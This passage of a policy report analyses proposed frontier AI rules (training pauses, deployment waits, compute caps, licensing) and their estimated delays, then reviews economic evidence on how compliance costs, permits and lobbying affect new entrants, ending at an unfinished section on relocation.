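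Those effects may be tiny. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Kokotajlo, added the delay to its model of how AI development might accelerate. Its median estimate is that the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

A six-week delay can shrink to three days because research continues during the pause. Staff can test better training methods on smaller models, using chips that the big run would have occupied. The January run benefits from six more weeks of discoveries than the November run would have had, so it should produce a better model and make up much of the lost time. This is the same effect as annawang's overhang. The 270-day delay in the example above therefore overstates the loss of capability, because each late model would be better than the one it replaced.

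Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. It covers only a pause in pretraining, so it probably leaves out the transfer of more than 100 people away from frontier work, which could matter more. It is also the median of a wide range of outcomes in a model that depends on guesses about how much AI speeds up research. When Lifland and colleagues published their November forecasts with an updated version of the model, they warned of possible errors but thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions. The true delay is longer if large pretraining runs matter more than the model assumes, or if small experiments teach researchers less.

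Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's figure, because Amodei was describing Anthropic's position against its rivals, and customers can switch to a competitor within six weeks. When someone builds a dangerous model depends on the whole industry, and Anthropic's competitors had not stopped. A law that delayed one company's run could therefore be expensive for that company and do very little to postpone the danger. Delaying every company's run would at least keep competitors from using the time to catch up.

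### Waiting periods and caps on computing power

Amodei also proposed a law requiring companies that train a significantly more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait, which is meant to stop AI systems from building their successors faster than people can follow. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait.

Forecasters expect a waiting period before deployment to slow progress more than a pretraining delay would, because it slows the research itself. But Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that a laboratory would continue its research during the wait with its best already deployed model, which is only slightly behind the new one. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, prefer to limit how much computing power a company may use to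 make its models more capable.

| Measure | Event postponed | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pause in pretraining (Lifland) | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait (Lifland) | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait (Lifland) | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
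| 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research (Larsen and Dean) | The "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself | About a year |

Most of the delays in the table come from one group's modeling, and Gould and Bostock used that group's model too, so the estimates are not independent. Lifland assumes that the 60- to 90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Under a rule that covered only significantly better models, a company could improve its models in steps too small to trigger a wait.

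The waits delay later events more than earlier ones. Lifland expects the 60- to 90-day wait to delay the automation of AI research by two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. This makes sense if each generation of models helps to build the next, since researchers who get one model late also finish the next one late. Amodei had written that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrived could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not provide that much time.

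The cap is a substantive rule. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% to 19% of its computing power and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%, so it could sell more while developing its next model more slowly. The government would still need a procedure to enforce the cap. Larsen and Dean propose that each company regularly disclose how it uses its computers and that an independent auditor verify the disclosures.

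elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge a cap about as good as a waiting period or slightly better, and would combine them if politics allowed. A cap slows research immediately, while the benefits of a wait are longer-term. An earlier proposal from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), includes a much longer wait, under which companies could use only models trained at least nine months earlier for AI research.

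### Approval before training or release

A waiting period ends on a known date whatever the testing has found, but under approval regulation the company cannot proceed until an official is satisfied. *Certified Safe* (2024) designs such a system for frontier AI, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft.

A developer planning a training run above a large computing threshold would apply for a training authorization. The application would describe the model, the schedule and the capabilities the developer expected, and the regulator would verify the safety and security measures. During training, the regulator would list what the developer had to demonstrate about the model before release, and the developer would plan an experiment for each item. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results.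 A model that passed would get a card stating the conditions for deploying it.

This design requires approval before training and again before release. It saves time by having the laboratory and the regulator agree on the release requirements while the model trains. The first approval can still delay every new generation of models, unless a laboratory can apply early for its next training run.

*Certified Safe* lists five main difficulties in putting the design into practice. A company might use a model internally without permission. Nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements for a safe model, or how to design experiments that reliably test each one. A computing threshold may catch harmless models, and the process could burden American developers.

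Some of these difficulties also affect safety cases, which many people propose as the document a regulator would read. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe and the developer has to argue otherwise. The paper's sketch of a safety case sets the limit at a one-in-ten-million chance per year that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths.

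A developer can argue that today's model is too weak to do such damage, but Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems. A regulator who applied the standard strictly might have to refuse all of those systems, which would make the procedure a ban. A regulator under pressure from companies might instead accept weak arguments, so companies would still have to do the paperwork but the public would get little protection.

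Amodei wants the government to be able to block releases and internal training runs that pose an unacceptable risk, under a well-defined process that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so poor. He supports the power anyway, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

Approval periods can also lengthen. *Certified Safe* notes that a liquid form of a common strep drug killed more than 100 people in 1937, and that Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The FDA had 60 days to reject an application. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required clinical trials for safety and effectiveness.

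### The bills in Congress

Three federal bills or drafts would regulate frontier models, but none is law. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one with a full licensing system, which would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This could delay public access to the model without stopping the laboratory from training its next one, unless the regulator also used its power to block.

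Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy wrote the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft circulated for comment before it is introduced. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which could slow development much more than a review before release. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. At METR's rate, time horizons would double five times in that period, from 27 hours to more than 800.

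The third proposal has already changed since Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act, with Representative Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. That version called for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that varied by developer size, and aimed to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place and adds the power to block, but sets no binding federal safety standards.

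Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. If they are right, companies may already be waiting for informal approval that no statute requires, even though the president's June order rules out mandatory licensing. A company that depends on the government's goodwill could find it hard to refuse a request to wait. Such delays would leave little public record, because there would be no application, deadline or written decision.

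A formal license could also allow lawsuits by outsiders, which today's AI laws do not provide for. Unless Congress wrote exemptions into the law, opponents of a model might ask a judge to set its license aside under the Administrative Procedure Act or NEPA, and a laboratory could sue over a refusal. The regulator would then have the same reason as a highway department, the risk of lawsuits, to write long documents and spend more time on them.

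Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, so the sponsors of these eleven will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

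## What compliance rules did to small firms in other industries

Rules that don't delay an AI laboratory can still cost it money, and a fixed cost takes up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Economists have studied whether such costs keep small firms out of several older industries, from cement to online advertising. Small firms were hurt badly in some industries and only briefly in others, and much of the difference depends on which firms had to pay.

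### Rules that cost newcomers more

Cement is heavy and cheap, so producers rarely ship it far. More than 80% of American cement travels less than 200 miles, and a typical regional market has about four producers. A rule that discourages one new plant can therefore raise prices across a region.

In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. Existing cement plants had to get operating permits, report their emissions regularly and pass certification tests, which the industry expected to cost $5 million to $10 million. Anyone building a new plant also had to hire environmental engineers to study its effects on local air and water, which cost another $5 million to $10 million. The Environmental Protection Agency took 12 years to finish the new emissions limits, so through the 1990s the burden on cement makers was almost entirely procedural.

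Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, used data from 1980 to 1999 to compare the US Portland cement industry before and after the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments. He inferred the cost of entering a market from a model in which firms open, expand and close plants to maximize profit. Under that model, if firms stop building in places where they used to build, entry must have become more expensive. Ryan counted 15 entries before 1990 and four afterwards, and estimated that the average cost of entry rose by 22%, from about $183 million to $223 million, while the costs of running and expanding a plant hardly changed.

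The estimated increase of $40 million is several times what the engineers' studies cost. Delay and uncertainty may explain the difference, but the estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about $2 million to $85 million, so the industry's figure could be right.

Ryan then simulated a regional market that starts with two producers, once with the old entry cost and once with the new one. Four companies compete in 132 of 200 simulated periods at the old cost, but in only 78 at the new one. Prices end up about 1.4% higher. The larger original producer earns about $33 million (6%) more, and its permit cost at most about $10 million. An ordinary compliance estimate, which adds up the cost of permits and reports, would have shown that company as worse off.

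Only firms already in the market earn the extra profit. In a simulated region with no plants, the higher entry cost reduced producers' profits by about a quarter, though that estimate is also imprecise. Firms that expected fewer rivals were willing to pay more to enter, which used up the gain from reduced competition.

The weakness in Ryan's study is that it compares one industry only with its own past, so the estimated effect of the amendments includes anything else that discouraged new plants after 1990. Inflation-adjusted cement prices fell by 38% during the 1980s, so the market was changing for other reasons too. Exits dropped from 51 before 1990 to six afterwards, and low prices probably caused many of the early ones. Ryan also assumes flat demand.

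### Firms that know the regulator

Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, estimated how the FDA's rules affected the research productivity of American drug companies with large and small research budgets, using trends in the United Kingdom to gauge what would have happened without the rules. Smaller companies suffered "devastating reductions" in productivity, while the largest apparently benefited because their sales rose.

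The comparison with Britain can show only the extra effect of the American system, because Britain regulated drugs too. Large drug companies could also move research between countries. If some shifted projects to Britain to avoid the FDA, British productivity would have risen, and the American losses would look worse than they were.

The FDA could have produced this pattern without favoring anyone. A reviewer who has read ten applications from one company knows how it runs its trials and can reach a decision sooner. A newcomer's first application takes longer, and a small company has less money to cover its expenses while it waits.

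Medical devices are a better test, because the FDA has sometimes relaxed its rules for one kind of device but not for similar ones. It sorts devices into three classes. Makers of Class III devices, the riskiest, must usually submit clinical evidence and win approval before selling them. Makers of Class II devices generally have to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Makers of most Class I devices only have to register their facilities. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, the Class III process cost an average of $75 million, while the Class II process cost an average of $24 million and delayed sales by ten months.

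Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied the effects of the FDA moving types of medical devices to a lower regulatory class. For instance, soft contact lenses went from Class III to Class II, and ventilator tubing went from Class II to Class I. Rogers compared each type with similar types that stayed in their class and with types that the FDA moved only years later. The groups had followed similar trends before the changes.

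| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patent filings | Up at least 140% | Up 62%, but not statistically significant in the preferred comparison |
| Companies new to the FDA or to patenting the device | Up 600% in FDA submissions | Up 72% in patents |
| Price of procedures that use the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious injuries and deaths | No consistent change | Fewer, with hospitalizations down 61% to 71% |

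The 600% increase is from a very low base. Before the change, a device type attracted about one new company every ten years, and afterwards it attracted about seven. Established device makers also entered the newly relaxed categories at about five times the earlier rate.

Companies with little FDA experience responded far more than the others when devices moved from Class III to Class II. The least experienced quarter of companies submitted about 850% more new devices, while the most experienced quarter submitted about 50% more. Rogers measured experience by the total days of approval delay a company had been through. Patenting also rose most among the companies with the fewest assets. Company size did not predict FDA experience in these data, so lack of money and lack of know-how seem to be separate handicaps. A rich company that has never dealt with a regulator may still lack the know-how.

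Ariel Stern, an economist at Harvard Business School, found in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk medical device waits 34%, or about 7.2 months, longer than the next one. She estimated that this delay costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing the device to market. Earlier research on drugs had found the opposite, an advantage for companies that came first.

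Stern attributes the wait to uncertainty, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. The FDA did not know how to judge the evidence, and the company did not know what evidence to collect. She found that the novelty of the technology had little to do with the wait. For nine kinds of device, the agency later published guidance on what an application should contain, and approval times for subsequent companies fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months.

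The fixed-cost argument depends on a rule costing every firm about the same. Stern's results suggest that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of device pays more while the regulator learns how to evaluate it, and that later applicants benefit. Any firm that goes first bears this extra cost, including an established one, but firms short of money are less able to afford it. Their share among pioneers was 25% to 52% lower than among the companies that followed. Stern's evidence doesn't prove that the FDA caused this gap, since inventing a new kind of device is expensive whatever the regulator does.

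### Customers who prefer a safe supplier

Large firms can also gain from a rule because their customers fear breaking it. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulators began enforcing on May 25, 2018, restricts how organizations collect and share personal data, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. Most websites share such data with outside vendors that place advertisements, host videos and count visitors. A website can reduce its legal risk by dropping some of these vendors.

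Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) observed this in *Privacy & market concentration*. Throughout 2018, they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites, using software to appear as a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of vendors' percentage market shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. They defined a vendor's market share as its share of all links between websites and vendors.

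| Change from just before enforcement | One week later | 27 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors per website | −14% | +0.3% |
| Advertising vendors per website | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among all vendors | +17% | +0.6% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | +25% | +6% |

Google and Facebook accounted for the increase in concentration. Among websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival and dropped one of them, 98.9% kept Google. When Johnson and colleagues leave out the two companies, concentration falls by 6%. Google and Facebook gained market share, but they lost business in absolute terms because the market shrank. The share of websites using Google's advertising platform, for example, fell from 62.8% to 57.2%.

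Johnson and colleagues found little evidence for the common expectation that large companies would benefit because users would more readily consent to share data with a name they knew. Concentration rose by about the same amount on websites with consent tools as on those without, so the websites themselves seem to have chosen the large vendors. They may have thought that Google was less likely to get them into trouble, or simply better at selling advertisements.

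By the end of 2018, concentration had returned to its starting level, except in advertising, the part of the business that regulators criticized most. Regulators were hardly enforcing the law, so the recovery doesn't show that it was harmless to small vendors. The first fines over website tracking came in December 2020, when France's regulator fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. Websites had cut vendors for fear of penalties, and most of the drop happened within two days of the deadline. Many websites added vendors back when no penalties came. If regulators had started by fining websites, the effect might have lasted much longer.

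The timing makes the short-run result convincing, but the later figures are harder to interpret. The GDPR applied to so many websites worldwide that there was no good comparison group. Vendor use had been growing by about 6% a year, so a return to the old level may still be a small loss relative to that trend. The data also count only relationships between websites and vendors, not revenue or prices.

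Sites with only a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly European visitors. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the fine depends on worldwide revenue, so a site with few European visitors risks the same fine as one with many but gains less from tracking them.

### Firms that stay small to avoid the rule

French labor law is the classic example of a threshold that discourages firms just below it from growing. A company that reaches 50 employees must set up a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. France has a clear bulge of companies just below that size, and the United States, which has no such rule, does not.

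The threshold also affects innovation. The share of French firms that innovate falls sharply just below 50 employees. When demand for their products grows, firms of that size increase their innovation less than other firms do.

Suppose a company has 48 employees, and the duties that start at 50 would cost it €50,000 a year. An improved product would bring in €30,000 a year in profit but require three more workers. Developing it would lose the company €20,000 a year, so the company wouldn't do it. If the product would bring in €500,000 a year instead, the company would hire the workers and pay for the added duties. The threshold should therefore discourage modest improvements much more than breakthroughs.

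A company with five employees and no plans to reach 50 can ignore these rules. They hurt firms that are about to outgrow the exemption, which often have the best chance of challenging a larger competitor.

Where the threshold depends on the product, companies can redesign the product to stay below it, just as a French firm can stop at 49 employees. Device makers and consultants interviewed for *Navigating Medical Device Certification* said firms limit what a device can do so that it falls into a less regulated class or outside Europe's medical device rules altogether. One innovator said the company kept its product in Class I on purpose. A consultant described clients who were terrified of the cost and ended up with a "less feature rich product". People who complain about a rule have an interest in exaggerating its effects, and interviews cannot show how common such redesigns are.

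*Do Regulatory Changes Seriously Affect the Medical Devices Industry*, a study of Czech device makers under stricter European rules, concludes that the rules may be a barrier for small and medium firms and stimulate innovation at large ones. Under the older rules, an assessment in the Czech Republic cost 150,000 to 600,000 crowns, or less than $30,000. The requirement to supply clinical data is a further burden. Some small companies may leave medicine for other products that use their skills and could still be profitable. Patients would then lose the devices these companies might have invented.

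### Whether innovation fell or only changed hands

If small firms leave and large ones take over their work, a rule redistributes profits without slowing the industry. The cement industry comes fairly close to this pattern. In Ryan's simulation of an established market, buyers lose a little over $60 million and the largest producer gains about $33 million, so roughly half of the buyers' loss goes to that producer. Output falls by about 3%, and total losses are just under 1% of the market's value to buyers and producers. Across 27 regional markets, those losses still exceed $800 million, before counting any benefit from cleaner air.

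In medical devices, by contrast, patenting for similar devices did not fall when the FDA moved a type of device to Class II, where review is lighter, so inventors had not simply switched from one device to another. The new patents were also better by the usual measures, with two to three times as many citations from later patents and about twice the market value. Established firms had not been doing this work under the stricter rules, which suggests that the heavier review had prevented some innovation altogether. Rogers also checked whether the entrants were old firms under new names, and found that only one of 20 new makers of spinal implants was a subsidiary.

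The evidence is narrower than those figures suggest. Rogers found only 12 cases in which the FDA moved a device from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. The agency chose devices it considered safe enough to move, most of them long established. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which discusses an earlier version of the paper, Matthew Fiedler warns that these devices were very different from the rest of Class III, so relaxing review for the others might not have the same effect. Rogers values the extra innovation at about $53 million a year for each device type, using standard assumptions about patent values. Fiedler questions that kind of estimate, partly because it may not account properly for the cost of research.

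Fiedler also doubted the safety findings. During the 1990s, the FDA began requiring or accepting injury reports from more sources, including distributors in 1993 and manufacturers in 1996. Many of the moves from Class II to Class I happened around then, which makes before-and-after comparisons of injuries unreliable. Rogers has since checked the results against the number of procedures performed and the share of reports that were serious, and still finds a decline.

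Rogers attributes much of the improvement to lawsuits. Companies selling Class II devices could often defend themselves in court by showing that they had complied with FDA rules, but they lost that defense when a device moved to Class I. Large companies, which have assets to lose, then increased their safety research more than small ones, which could go bankrupt instead of paying. When the FDA moved a device from Class III to Class II, serious events tended to become a larger share of reports if the technology was less than about 30 years old and a smaller share if it was older.

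The largest drug companies gained sales, but sales do not measure innovation, so Thomas's results are compatible with a fall in total research. Under the GDPR, the drop in website vendors was temporary, but Johnson and colleagues cite research by Jian Jia and co-authors that links the law to lower venture investment in European technology firms. Investors may have moved that money to large companies or other countries, so the decline does not necessarily mean less innovation overall.

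French labor law is the clearest case of compliance rules causing a loss that isn't a competitor's gain. Permanent duties begin all at once when a firm reaches 50 employees. If a company abandons an invention to stay below that size, no other firm receives it, although a larger one may eventually think of it. Economists estimate that the rule reduces innovation across the French economy by 5.7%, a figure that depends on a model of how firms grow. Lawmakers could reduce the effect by phasing in the duties gradually, so that a firm never faces a large bill for hiring one more person.

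## Whether compliance costs keep new firms from the AI frontier

Compliance costs kept new cement makers and device companies out when those costs were large compared with the cost of entry. Training a frontier model costs far more than opening a cement plant, so similar paperwork should matter less. How much less depends on the annual costs of complying and competing.

### What compliance costs

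Official estimates are little help in measuring these costs. The European Commission published its impact assessment for the AI Act in 2021, before lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models. Fiscal analyses of state bills mainly cover the state's own spending.

O'Keefe and Frazier collect compliance-cost figures from other laws. California estimated that its consumer privacy act would cost businesses about $55 billion in initial compliance, but that law covers much of the state's economy, while SB 53 puts its main duties on a handful of companies. A more useful estimate is that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labor costs on all regulatory tasks.

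The three state laws might cost a newcomer above the revenue threshold roughly $5 million a year. This assumes $1 million for an audit and $4 million for ten full-time employees, at $400,000 each including overhead, to write the framework, run the reporting and answer the auditor. A laboratory with 1,000 employees at that cost would spend $400 million on labor, and 1.34% of that, the share that covers tax, employment and every other kind of rule, is $5.4 million. The $5 million estimate is therefore probably high for laws about one subject.

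New York also charges large developers for its regulator. A board that California considered for children's chatbots would have cost the state $7.5 million to $15 million a year. If New York's office cost the same and six companies split the bill equally, each would pay $1.25 million to $2.5 million a year, which would do little to keep new firms from the frontier.

The European duties are harder to price because they include reducing risks as well as documenting them. One guess is that they double a newcomer's bill to $10 million. A leading laboratory's bill might be four times as large because an auditor would have more models and staff to examine. Much of that isn't new spending, though, because the leading laboratories had already published safety frameworks.

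### What competing costs

The largest training investment in 2017 was about $600,000, and by 2024 the most capable models cost over $100 million, according to *Certified Safe*. Investment was doubling every nine months, and at that rate training a leading model would cost around $900 million by the end of 2026. If Appenzeller and Perault are right that as much as 90% of a model's cost comes before the final training run, the total could be several billion dollars.

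In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) explain why fixed costs favor a few firms even without regulation. Training, like compliance, is a fixed cost, but a far larger one. Chips, data and skilled researchers are also scarce. They conclude that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. By contrast, a leaked memo by a Google engineer claimed that spring that the business had no significant barriers to entry.

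Neither prediction has quite come true, since five or six companies have traded the lead. But newcomers have needed rich backers. In 2023 Microsoft was backing OpenAI, and Alphabet was backing Anthropic. *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026) describes a more recent example, a Texas campus that Nexus Data Centers is building for Anthropic. (This is Michael Thomas of Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, not the economist who studied drug companies.) Google guaranteed Anthropic's lease and power payments, which helped Nexus get a $15 billion loan, and Google would receive about 20% of the project in return. A startup without a guarantor like Google would struggle to raise that much, whatever the regulations.

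### Three firms

The table compares a leading laboratory about the size of Anthropic last summer, a well-funded newcomer just above the $500 million threshold, and a startup below that threshold that has trained one model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The spending figures and compliance costs are assumptions chosen to be plausible.

| | Leading laboratory | Newcomer | Startup |
|---|---|---|---|
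| Annual revenue | $65 billion | $600 million | $20 million |
| Annual spending | $50 billion | $3 billion | $100 million |
| Cost of the state laws | $20 million | $5 million | $0.2 million |
| As a share of spending | 0.04% | 0.17% | 0.2% |
| Cost with the EU duties added | $40 million | $10 million | $5.2 million |
| As a share of spending | 0.08% | 0.33% | 5.2% |

As the fixed-cost argument predicts, the newcomer bears a heavier burden relative to its spending, about four times the leader's. But that burden is a third of one percent of the newcomer's spending, which is unlikely to decide whether investors put $3 billion into a company. A modest rise in chip prices would cost the company more.

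The European duties could matter for the startup because Europe has no revenue test to exempt it. Training at the states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023, so a run at Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ would have cost about $10 million. If the cost of computing halves every two years, the same run now costs about $3.5 million, less than the $5 million assumed for a year of European compliance. The startup could ask the Commission for an exemption or stay out of Europe, and its total development cost is much higher than the cost of the final run. Even so, Europe's threshold could make compliance a real barrier to small developers.

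### At what cost the answer changes

Ryan estimated a 22% rise in entry costs for cement. The same percentage increase would add $660 million a year to the newcomer's spending, or 66 times its assumed compliance bill. AI investors hoping for enormous returns may tolerate a larger increase than cement makers did, but a more cautious limit is 5% of spending, or $150 million a year.

The cost of an audit alone would not reach either limit. If the annual audit cost $10 million instead of $1 million, the newcomer's total compliance cost would rise to $19 million, about 0.6% of its spending.

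Licensing could reach the lower one, mostly through delay. Suppose the newcomer earns all of its $600 million in revenue from one model, which competitors will make obsolete on a fixed date a year from now. A 90-day review before release would cost it about $148 million in lost sales. The leading laboratory would lose money too, but it could keep selling its previous model to existing customers. The newcomer could also reduce its loss this way, unless this is its first model.

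The cost of compulsory liability insurance is the hardest to predict. A law could require each developer to carry $1 billion of cover. If insurers put the chance of a full claim at one in 200 a year and charged twice the expected loss, the annual premium would be $10 million. At one in 20, it would be $100 million. Nobody has a claims history for AI catastrophes, so insurers might charge far more than the risk justified or refuse to sell cover at all. If the law then let developers insure themselves, the leading laboratory could set aside $1 billion from less than a week's revenue, but the newcomer would need 20 months' worth. The newcomer would in effect need insurers' approval to operate, and might not get it.

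The automation that O'Keefe and Frazier expect could lower compliance costs, and it would help a company with few compliance staff the most.

### Firms that the frontier rules miss

Most AI companies never train a frontier model. Many adapt one that somebody else trained, and the state frontier laws mostly don't cover them. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek found that the market for models behind the frontier was dynamic and competitive, partly because Meta had released its LLaMA model to outside researchers, who built many versions of it. They worried more that the producers of the best models would extend their power into the businesses that depend on those models.

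Rules that discourage open-weight releases could therefore hurt firms that adapt those models, even if the rules don't apply to them. For example, a required six-month wait before releasing parameters wouldn't affect a company that only sells access to a model running on its own computers. An open-weight developer would have to hold its model back, and better ones might be available by the time it came out. An order to withdraw a model would also be harder for an open-weight developer to follow, because a company can switch off its own service but can't recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded. Europe's lighter paperwork for open-weight models doesn't remove these differences.

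Companies that use AI to make decisions about people face a separate problem because each state may write its own rules. A firm with $3 million in revenue that sells software for screening job applicants would pay $300,000 a year, or 10% of its revenue, if it operated in ten states and each state's rules required $30,000 in legal work. The newcomer in the table pays less than 1% of its revenue to comply with all three frontier laws. If Congress overrode those laws, the screening firm's compliance costs would not change.

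There is some evidence that broad rules on ordinary software hurt small firms. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper which found that Europe's GDPR led about a third of the apps in Google's store to exit. Most of those apps were not potential competitors to Google, and very few makers of hiring software would train a frontier model. The damage to small software firms may be serious, but it is weak evidence about who reaches the frontier.

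### Permits as a barrier

Delays in data-center permits can cost much more than complying with the AI laws. If Nexus had drawn its whole $15 billion loan at 8% interest when a permit freeze stopped work, a one-year halt would cost $1.2 billion in interest. At the $10 billion per gigawatt that Meta's Louisiana campus costs, a newcomer's 100-megawatt site would cost about $1 billion. If the newcomer borrowed that amount at the same rate, a one-year halt would cost $80 million in interest, eight times its assumed compliance bill for the AI laws.

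A freeze on new permits also makes existing ones more valuable. By Thomas's count, on-site gas plants for Texas data centers already hold air permits for 24 gigawatts, but only about 3 gigawatts are operating or under construction. The owners of the rest could wait out the new moratorium Hinojosa wants, or charge more for their sites.

Many of the permit holders aren't AI laboratories. University of Houston's *What happens when an emerging industry decides to secede* describes Pacifico Energy, a developer that says it holds the country's largest air permit for power generation, for 7.65 gigawatts on a West Texas ranch. The second-largest belongs to the developer of Project Matador, near Amarillo. Both developers need customers, and a new AI firm with enough money could become one. The barrier for new firms is higher rent, which large laboratories can pay more easily.

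Large laboratories may not be safe from a freeze either. A campus under construction for OpenAI in Shackelford County has a permit for 709 megawatts, less than half the power it needs. Anthropic's Nexus campus has a permit for about 490 of its planned 1,600 megawatts and no utility connection, so the rest depends on a second permit. Thomas thinks the Anthropic project faces much more risk. A new freeze would leave a laboratory in this position with an expensive building and too little power to run it fully, while a newcomer that had not started building would lose only time.

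SpaceX has done better, getting one of the first permits Texas issued after the freeze. Thomas's team, which checks the state's permit database daily, found that Texas had approved 2.9 gigawatts of on-site gas plants within a few days. SpaceX's 35 temporary turbines made up about a quarter of that.

SpaceX had several advantages unrelated to the order of approval. Satellite images show that it began installing the turbines before it had the permit. The 956 Report's *35 Gas Turbines, One Data-Processing Code* (2026) found that the company's filing capped nitrogen oxide emissions 1.14 tons below a federal threshold, much like the New Mexico filings that state officials disputed. The site is near the Port of Brownsville, and the city had recently removed the land from its boundaries, so the local data center moratorium did not apply, according to KRGV's *SpaceX to build $24 billion data center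 in South Texas, sidestepping moratorium* (2026). Garcia's *SpaceX plans $24 billion data center project in Starbase* (2026) reported that the city of Starbase, home to SpaceX's launch site, then scheduled a hearing on a possible tax break.

Musk's companies had taken similar risks before. E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* describes a Mississippi site that received its Clean Air Act permit after being accused of already generating power illegally. A startup could not easily do the same if its lenders required permits before construction.

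Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* explains that Texas let some data centers, including OpenAI's flagship site in Abilene, begin with minor air permits meant for small businesses. These permits are quick to get and involve little review. A new firm with a good lawyer could also apply for one, and its smaller site might fit the category better.

### Which companies backed the bills

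If the large laboratories wanted regulation to keep competitors out, SB 1047 was a better opportunity than the laws that followed, because its training-cost test could have covered a young company with no revenue. OpenAI opposed the bill in an August 2024 letter to its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk, who owned xAI, publicly supported it.

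Anthropic also endorsed the lighter SB 53. OpenAI did not, and urged California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed up to comparable federal or European arrangements. In New York, a political fund whose backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

Stigler's version of capture theory fits this record poorly, because three of the largest companies fought the bill most likely to burden newcomers. Anthropic's record fits the Salop and Scheffman version somewhat better, because a company that already publishes a safety framework pays less than its competitors to comply with a law requiring one. But forcing a rival with billions in revenue to spend another $20 million a year would hardly be worth the lobbying, so Anthropic was more likely motivated by belief in the danger of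 AI or concern for its own reputation.

Licensing is different because it could cost a newcomer enough to discourage entry. *Certified Safe* lists Altman and Amodei among the public supporters of approval regulation, citing their 2023 answers to the Senate. Altman has since backed away from that position, but Amodei has not. Vipra and Korinek warn regulators to watch for incumbents who lobby for rules that deter entry, but they also want the most capable models to meet safety and quality standards, perhaps under oversight like that of public utilities. A laboratory that supported Schiff's licensing bill could be trying to keep competitors out or to make AI safer. Its position on exemptions and faster reviews for small developers would be better evidence of its motive than its support for the bill.

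## Whether development moves to other places

"Relocation" can mean four things. A company that finds a rule too expensive can train its models in another state or country, move its headquarters and staff, or stay where it is and withhold a product from the place with the strict rule. The technical lead can also pass to foreign researchers while the regulated companies wait, even if no company moves.

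### What a company gives up by leaving

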